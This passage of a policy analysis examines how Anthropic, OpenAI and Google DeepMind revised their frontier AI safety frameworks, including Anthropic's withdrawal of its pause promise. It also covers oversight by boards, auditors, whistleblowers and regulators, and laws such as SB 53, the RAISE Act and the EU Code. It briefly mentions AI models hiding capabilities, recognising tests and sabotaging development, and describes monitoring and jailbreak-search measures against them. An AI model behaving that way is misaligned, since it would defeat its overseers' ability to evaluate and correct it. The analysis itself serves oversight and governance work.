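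Even without a waiver or a new law, a company can take account of competitors by tying its promise to what they publish or release. It can raise its safeguards to match theirs without asking anyone to agree. Publicly offering to stop if named rivals also stop is legally riskier, because the plaintiffs allege that the companies reached their agreement through such public offers and replies.

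## Changing the commitment after it has been made

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without using the policy's escape clause. Using the clause would have obliged the company to press the US government for regulation, while rewriting the policy required only the approval of Anthropic's board.

A commitment about future models has to allow for changes, because its drafters will get some things wrong. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an example. The 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't require those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. Keeping the original wording would have used money and staff time for little gain in safety.

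If a company can rewrite any requirement whenever it likes, it will keep a burdensome promise only as long as withdrawing it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Withdrawal mostly hurts the company's reputation, so an amendment rule works partly by making changes easy to notice.

### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog, whether the change weakens a safeguard or corrects a typing error.

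The trust cannot veto changes, but it has some power over the people who approve them. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. If all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree, they can dissolve the trust. Legal experts told NPR that founders and shareholders could use this power to override the trust in a dispute about safety. This possibility became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public and took on investors who expect a return.

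Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, proposed changes go to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The framework also calls for a review at least once a year. Google DeepMind described its first framework as exploratory and said it expected the document to change substantially.

Anthropic's rule doesn't require advance notice, and version 3.0 took effect on the day the company announced it. Anthropic keeps every version since 2023 on its website, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent small revisions, but not for version 3.0. The changelog entry calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, which never uses the word "pause". The policy's introduction explains that Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what other developers do, but a reader would have had to compare two long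 documents to find everything the company had withdrawn.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that sentence and reorganised most of the provisions that followed from it.

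| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards are inadequate | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept as a minimum, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state hackers, roughly RAND's SL4 | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safety levels above ASL-3 | Named but largely undefined | Replaced by a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety |
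| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards | A public roadmap of goals, most with target dates and none binding |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from Anthropic's models |

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when the company knows little about its rivals, because the starting requirements then stay in place, and these are now weaker.

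Williams and Freund found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could no longer maintain the ASL-3 protections, which are the new minimum that it promises unconditionally.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic said it restructured the policy because test results were ambiguous, the political climate was unfavourable and the higher safeguards were difficult to achieve alone. It wanted to make the change before its models reached the levels where these problems would force a decision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

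Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the original design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He didn't think current AI systems posed a high risk of catastrophe, and the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time. He wanted to remove requirements that he felt were distorting the company's safety work.

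These explanations support different remedies. If the old requirements were badly designed, Anthropic could have replaced them with better ones that were still binding. If the problem was that rivals wouldn't follow, a better design wouldn't have helped, and the company had to choose between falling behind and giving up the promise. Version 3.0 addressed both problems at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakening each required.

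### Whether people had relied on the promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, also reproduces an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the document.

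After the rewrite, Hubinger maintained that he had claimed only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. These are different claims, since a condition can be clear and still be easy to repeal. But people who ask when a company will pause usually want to know what it will do, and an answer that doesn't mention that the company can change the condition is likely to mislead them.

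Karnofsky pointed out to critics that the policy had always allowed for revision. He thought a completely new kind of safety policy was bound to change dramatically, and said he would never have agreed to limit changes to its details. He added that his own writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses and treated regulation as the goal. He was also surprised that critics had offered so few specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. One critic had said that people made career decisions because of the promise, but did not name them.

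The documents support part of each side's case. A close reader of the policy could see that Anthropic might revise it and, from 2024, that a footnote excused the company if a competitor behaved recklessly. But the footnote set conditions, which suggests that Anthropic meant to handle competition through that exception and its duties rather than by repealing the promise. Everyone had also known about competition from the start, so a right to revise the policy in light of new knowledge fits the change to the self-copying trigger much better than it fits the 2026 retreat over competition.

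Commentators disagree less about what Anthropic should have done by 2026. Habryka considers the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he also thinks the company should stop scaling and campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz says that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the promise later. The critics want Anthropic to face consequences for breaking its promise, partly because other companies and governments will otherwise learn that they can break such promises without any. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like, but argued that the new commitments still had "some heft".

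Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but also because a pause would have sent a signal that a worrying report can't. They became more positive after comparing the company's options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for playing down its share of the risk. Or it could withdraw the promise openly and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last option and judged that the roadmap and the Risk Reports added value. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

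They still think that Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly without giving up much. For example, it could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve deploying models above a certain capability. Neither measure depends on what competitors do, so the argument about competition doesn't explain why the company left them out.

### Four more versions in five months

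Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the first 29 months and, after version 3.0, another four by 8 July 2026. Some of these later changes made the policy stricter and others weakened it.

Version 3.1, in April, clarified the AI-research threshold and stated that Anthropic could still pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose whenever it had redacted a passage, but it also reduced the number of employees who must see the full report from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200. Anthropic explained that some of the information had become too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The change also means that fewer people can notice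 a misleading omission.

The Risk Reports are the most substantial of the replacements. In each one, Anthropic must explain what could go wrong, what safeguards it has in place and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model appears to add little to the risk from rivals' models. If Anthropic later departs from the safeguards it has described, it must track and report the change, but this requirement does not prevent it from weakening them.

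The first report appeared with version 3.0, and another followed about six months later. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as a model recognising tests more often than the company believes. Outsiders can challenge each step of such an argument, which they could not do with the old policy's finding that a model was below a threshold.

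METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but most readers can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider study of how fast the company's research was speeding up, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions limit how far a published report can replace a promise to stop, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the company, just as they would have to trust it to keep a promise.

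### How the roadmap goals have fared

The roadmap is easier to judge than the reports because Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of each goal after the company completes or changes it.

| Goal | First target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal set |
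| First phase of a model high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met by 8 July |
| Checks that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
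| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Central records of all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Broad improvements to internal security | 1 July 2027 | Still open; scope widened in October |

This is a fairly good record for a list of non-binding goals, and some of the results are impressive. The automated jailbreak search matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. However, Anthropic judges its own success, and the easiest goals to meet required only a report or the start of a project.

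The history of the high-security environment shows why a company might want flexible goals. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase because it preferred to spend the effort on fixing ordinary weaknesses sooner. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. A binding deadline in May would have taken people away from more urgent work. But Anthropic also did less on physical security than it had set out to do, which is not obvious from the phrase "broadly achieved".

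The retired alignment goal is more worrying. Anthropic reported that it had kept its published principles for Claude up to date and assessed its models against them, but had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than intended. It had also checked a sample of training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running these checks routinely. It removed the goal eighteen days after the target date, while it considered what to aim for next.

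The policy requires the roadmap to contain concrete plans for alignment as well as for security, safeguards and government policy. Since October, the alignment part has contained little more than a continuing promise to update the published principles within 90 days of deploying a model trained on new ones. A few months earlier, Anthropic had loosened that promise too, by counting the 90 days from deployment instead of from any relevant internal update.

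Three weeks after retiring the goal, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI-research threshold, which was the first serious test of the new arrangement. The policy lists what the company plans to do at that threshold, including keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage. The target date for those records was still seven weeks away. An if-then commitment in its original form would have required Anthropic to finish the records or hold back the work that made them necessary, but version 3.0 allowed that work to continue without them. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The announcement was based partly on expected future models, so the records may be ready before those models are, but no rule requires this.

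At the end of November the company slowed down anyway. It delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). In October, Amodei had replied to a critic who counted version 3.0 among the company's failings. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as filtering biology questions aggressively and delaying its Mythos model.

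Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is short for an extended pause, though the pause on releases has no fixed end. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes stop without being obliged to, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it, which is the situation the old promise was meant for.

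### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite also mixed corrections with retreats. It dropped the flawed method of scoring the remaining risk, but it introduced the exception for competitors and removed persuasion from the list of dangers the framework tracks. Someone who approved of the first change had to accept the other two, because the company issued them as one document.

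The problem with the revision announced in August 2026 was instead that it came late. OpenAI had no written security standard for Critical models, so it had to work out what its framework required while deciding how much of Astra's training to stop. Anthropic has often changed requirements just before they applied, but leaving them unwritten until a model arrives gives a company at least as much freedom.

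Google DeepMind's framework mostly became more specific. In February 2025 the company recommended a level of security for each of its thresholds, and in September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. But the February version also described some measures as recommendations for the industry, and said the company's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic did much the same a year later. Google DeepMind attracted less attention partly because it had never firmly promised to pause, so it had less to withdraw.

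### Changes made just before a requirement applied

Readers can use Anthropic's changelog to compare the dates of its revisions with the dates of events that would have tested the old wording.

| Date | What Anthropic narrowed or removed | What was close |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | It activated ASL-3 on 22 May |
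| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 protection against insiders | The same activation, eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | The lower of two AI-research thresholds | Two weeks earlier, it had found this threshold hard to rule out |
| 8 July 2026 | The AI-research threshold, so that AI-driven progress counts only if it seems likely to accelerate further | METR found it plausible that models of 15 July had crossed the threshold |

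The change of 14 May is the clearest case. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so protecting against them would barely change the risk.

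The argument is plausible, but most of it would have applied equally in October 2024, when the company last rewrote the standard. Anthropic called the new revision minor and didn't say whether it could have met the earlier wording by 22 May. An outsider therefore can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened a requirement it was about to miss. In his list of what went wrong with the policy, Mowshowitz complains that requirements changed "when inconvenient".

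Timing alone doesn't prove bad faith. A company learns most about a requirement when it tries to meet it, so honest corrections will also cluster just before the due date. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. It explained that the short interval had led its staff to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. That may well be true, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient could give the same explanation. The evidence from the March 2025 change is also mixed, because the same update defined several of the higher thresholds that the old promise had been meant to produce. The wording of the threshold became stricter in July 2026, but Anthropic still announced four months later that it had met the threshold.

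Drafters can make honest corrections easier to recognise by delaying any loosening that a developer needs for its next model. A commitment could let stricter rules take effect at once but require 90 days' public notice for looser ones. The insider change published on 14 May 2025 would then have taken effect on 12 August. In the meantime, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against those insiders or say openly that it couldn't.

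A 90-day notice period is long when capabilities double in less than four months, and an outdated rule can do harm in the meantime. The commitment could therefore let an independent body, such as Anthropic's trust, approve an earlier date in writing. It should also require the company to list each obligation it is removing and when it expected that obligation to apply. In February 2026, this rule would have required Anthropic to list its promise to pause.

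## Outside checks and legal force

A rule about changing a commitment is useful only if someone can tell when the company breaks it and can act. The people who can check range from the company's own staff to government regulators. In general, the more independent they are, the less they can see, and very few of them can stop a model.

### Who can see a breach and who can stop it

The officer in charge of the framework is the person closest to the decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive normally approve each risk report, so the officer sees the evidence early and can refuse to sign. OpenAI gives a similar role to its Safety Advisory Group, though the company's leaders can decide without it. At both companies, the people in these roles answer to the executives whose launch they might delay.

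Employees who run the tests and training jobs may be the first to notice a broken promise. They can't stop a release, but they can tell someone who might. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The developer must send whoever made a report monthly updates on its response. Every quarter, it must tell its directors and officers about such reports, leaving out anyone a report accuses. Covered employees may also go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. If one of them shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

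These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees can also report only the problems they know about, and in July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of staff who must receive its full risk report to a minimum of 200.

An internal audit team checks systematically for problems that an employee might notice only by chance. For example, it could check a company's computing records against the list of training runs the company says it has paused. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites Jonas Schuett's argument that developers need such teams because pausing is expensive, which gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Auditors can't order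 a halt. If they report only to the executive who wants the release, their findings may go no further, so they need direct access to the board.

The board can overrule the executives and stop a release or a training run. But directors mostly see what managers and auditors bring to them. The board also has a duty to the company, which may lose customers during a pause.

External evaluators have usually depended on the developer for access, and Anthropic has begun to give some of them much more. Since mid-October 2026, six METR researchers have had access to its new models similar to that of employees, according to *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, a news report from the Italian site Punto Informatico. Amodei calls them embedded evaluators. They can find problems in a model that the company uses only internally, which testers of a public product cannot.

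Embedded evaluators still have no power to stop anything, and a company can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings on the pace of its research. They assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, whereas a compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company could pass either check while failing the other.

Regulators can legally demand information and punish a company that withholds it, but in practice they see mainly what companies must send by law. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of each large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law gives the office no power to block a model.

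### How governments took up the idea

Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their policies on "responsible capability scaling", its name for a scheme very like METR's. In its guidance, the government suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance, decide which safeguards each threshold would require, and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic described its first policy in response to this request.

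At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies initially signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhang and colleagues count 20 signatories in all. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. The UK government reported at the time that, in the most extreme cases, the companies had agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

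This is an if-then commitment to halt, and its wording makes no exception for cases where a competitor goes ahead. It is weaker than it looks because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. A company could set its threshold by how much risk its model adds to the risk from rivals' models, which would create such an exception in practice. The pledge includes no penalty for breaking it, and several signatories never published a framework.

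At the end of the summit, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The laws passed since then still leave companies to set their own thresholds.

In July 2025 two Chinese organisations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, published a similar framework, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line would need stronger protections and more oversight before work continued. A model that crossed a red line could face restrictions on its release or further development. The two organisations offered the framework as an example for developers to adopt, so it doesn't bind any of them.

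Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test models before release and throughout their use, but the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote contain no capability threshold or promise to halt.

Since 2023, China's government has required providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, a power that most Western governments lack. These assessments mainly concern political content, discrimination and reliability, rather than catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators add tests for catastrophic risks and require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. They would fit these requirements into the prevention and early-warning stages of China's existing system for handling emergencies. Because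 the government already controls release, it could make a threshold binding without creating a new kind of licence.

### What the laws require

Four legal texts now refer to company frameworks. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The other three are US state laws: California's SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises.

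| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties under the AI Act from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who needs a framework | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models; other providers must show equivalent compliance | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
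| Thresholds | Company sets its own, including at least one that no current model has reached | Company sets its own | Company sets its own | Company sets its own |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; other limits for other harms | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
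| Outside checks | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | None required, but the framework must cover the use of third parties | As in California | Annual compliance audit |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| If the company rewrites its framework | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a record of changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | As in California | As in California |

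The state laws require each large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, but they don't name a capability at which a developer must stop. Breaking a promise to pause can therefore lead to a fine if the promise is in the framework, but a framework that promises only "appropriate" measures leaves much less to enforce. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. New York's law counters this slightly by requiring companies to describe their approach "in detail".

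The EU Code comes closer to a general if-then rule. Its signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company defines what is acceptable, but must do so in advance. The AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which none of the three state laws allows.

The Code remains voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and has told them they can count on "increased trust". A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but it can't cite the Code as evidence that it has.

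### Gaps in the state laws

A developer in California can change its framework before it tells the public. Suppose it finds on 1 March that its model has crossed a threshold that requires it to halt training. It could apparently remove that requirement the same day, keep training, and publish the new text with its reasons by 31 March. SB 53 doesn't specify what counts as a good reason. The company couldn't make a materially misleading statement about its compliance in the meantime, but it could stay silent. Giving 90 days' notice before weakening a rule, as suggested earlier, would let the public know before the change took effect.

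It may also be unclear which document the law enforces. OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the separate document it wrote to address Californian and European law. The newer document refers to the older one, so a court might treat both as binding. A company can avoid this uncertainty by putting the pause clause in the document it publishes to comply with the law.

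The incident reports leave out some of the events that matter most to an if-then commitment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only once it has caused death or bodily injury. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't count as an incident, so the company would cover it in its next summary for the state or in the report it must publish when it releases the model. OpenAI told the public about its doubts over Astra within a day, though these rules would have let it wait.

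The fines are also small compared with the cost of a pause. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that must have a framework, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue. A state fine would still be embarrassing, and the attorney general could reveal facts that hurt the company more than the payment, but the money alone wouldn't deter a company from breaking its promise.

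Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the law's maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law also left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The law did create an office in the Department of Financial Services that can require additional reports from developers and charge them for the cost of oversight.

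Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must report material departures from the framework's requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This should make it much harder for a developer to miss a promised test or safeguard unnoticed. However, the auditor checks only whether the developer follows its framework, so a company with weak thresholds could still get an excellent report. State officials receive the redacted version too, and the developer keeps the full one.

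### The White House Accord and the voluntary reviews

There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that they agreed to set up:

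- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

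The accord covers most of the checks described above and gives the board direct contact with the auditors. But it has no if-then trigger. It doesn't name a capability that would require stronger safeguards, or require a company to hold back a model until it has fixed a problem. As Business Standard notes, it also doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

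Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The text allows that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Until then, a company that wants to use the layers to enforce an if-then commitment has to supply the thresholds and the pause clause itself.

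The federal government had already arranged to examine some models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that leading companies agreed to a voluntary system at a White House meeting in August. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch. The reviews reportedly cover closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Under a presidential order from June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to decide may be classified.

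This system has a trigger for a review, but no publicly known trigger for safeguards or a halt. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers would do if they found a dangerous capability. During the review, the developer would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. This unusually strict requirement would restrict internal deployment, which many other proposals neglect. The system appears not to cover open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release.

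Making such a review compulsory would not by itself make it an if-then rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and the developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would matter only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It thought government assessors might be faster than a new industry of private ones, because they would have only about five frontier developers to cover.

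### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws were not enough and that the government should block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's proposal that month covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

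On 30 November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei went further and outlined five principles for federal legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes what each would involve:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
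2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Evaluators with access similar to employees' would work inside the companies.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress on safeguards.

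The fifth principle is an if-then commitment in legal form. It would restore much of what Anthropic removed from its policy in February, when it argued that stopping made little sense if competitors carried on. A federal law would remove that objection for American competitors but not for foreign ones. Amodei calls his proposal an early outline, and its effect would depend on where the thresholds were set and who decided whether a model had crossed one.

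The waiting period is easier to assess because it doesn't depend on a capability test. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, 14 days is roughly an eighth of a doubling, and 60 to 90 days is 55 to 82 percent of one. The slowdown would probably be smaller than these fractions because researchers could keep using older models while they waited. The main benefit of the waiting period might be to give evaluators time to examine a model before researchers use it to build its successor.

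Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. Under his proposal, companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. He considers liability vital but not sufficient, because companies' incentives don't reflect the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

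### The case against mandatory rules

Karnofsky (2024), who supports if-then commitments, warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that regulating too early could lock in bad rules and obstruct progress, because the risks were still poorly understood. He compared the early frameworks to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He thought policymakers should encourage this process, and critics should look at how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

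That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Companies have since had almost two years to revise their frameworks, and some of the revisions removed promises instead of improving them. His concern about rigid rules still applies to the choice of thresholds, which have changed several times as companies learned more. A statute could impose the duty to halt and leave the thresholds to a regulator that can update them.

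Trump's main objection is that strict rules could slow American companies and let China catch up. Amodei would tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment so that the United States can be more cautious. Both positions depend partly on a forecast of how well export controls will work. If the controls fail, a threshold that binds only American developers could give the lead to a country with weaker safeguards. But the objection is a weak argument against securing model weights, since stealing them would also help China catch up.

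Critics also worry about smaller companies. The revenue limit of $500 million is meant to protect them, but startups dispute that it frees them from higher compliance costs, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Part of the reason is that SB 53 still applies to a developer below the limit if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer doesn't need a framework, but it must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents. These duties cost little compared with such a training run. A secret government review could do more harm to competition if customers came to prefer "government-approved" models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Nolan that the administration was creating a licensing system behind closed doors.

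People who fear superintelligent AI object that the proposed rules are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban avoids having to decide which safeguards are enough, but someone would still need a test of whether an AI was too powerful, and an ambiguous result would be just as hard to interpret.

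Congress could also weaken existing rules. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Zhang and colleagues note that overriding state law generally requires an act of Congress, not just an executive order. Punto Informatico expects the new Democratic majority to improve the prospects for AI legislation, but the president can veto it.

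### Whether anyone has enforced a framework

By early December 2026, there were no public reports of a regulator fining a company for breaking its safety framework, or of a court ruling that a company had done so. Most of the legal powers were new. California's had existed for 11 months, and the EU had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for four months. The laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

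Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties against a developer that breaks its own framework, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private citizens no right to sue under them. An employee, customer or rival who found a breach would have to persuade the state to act.

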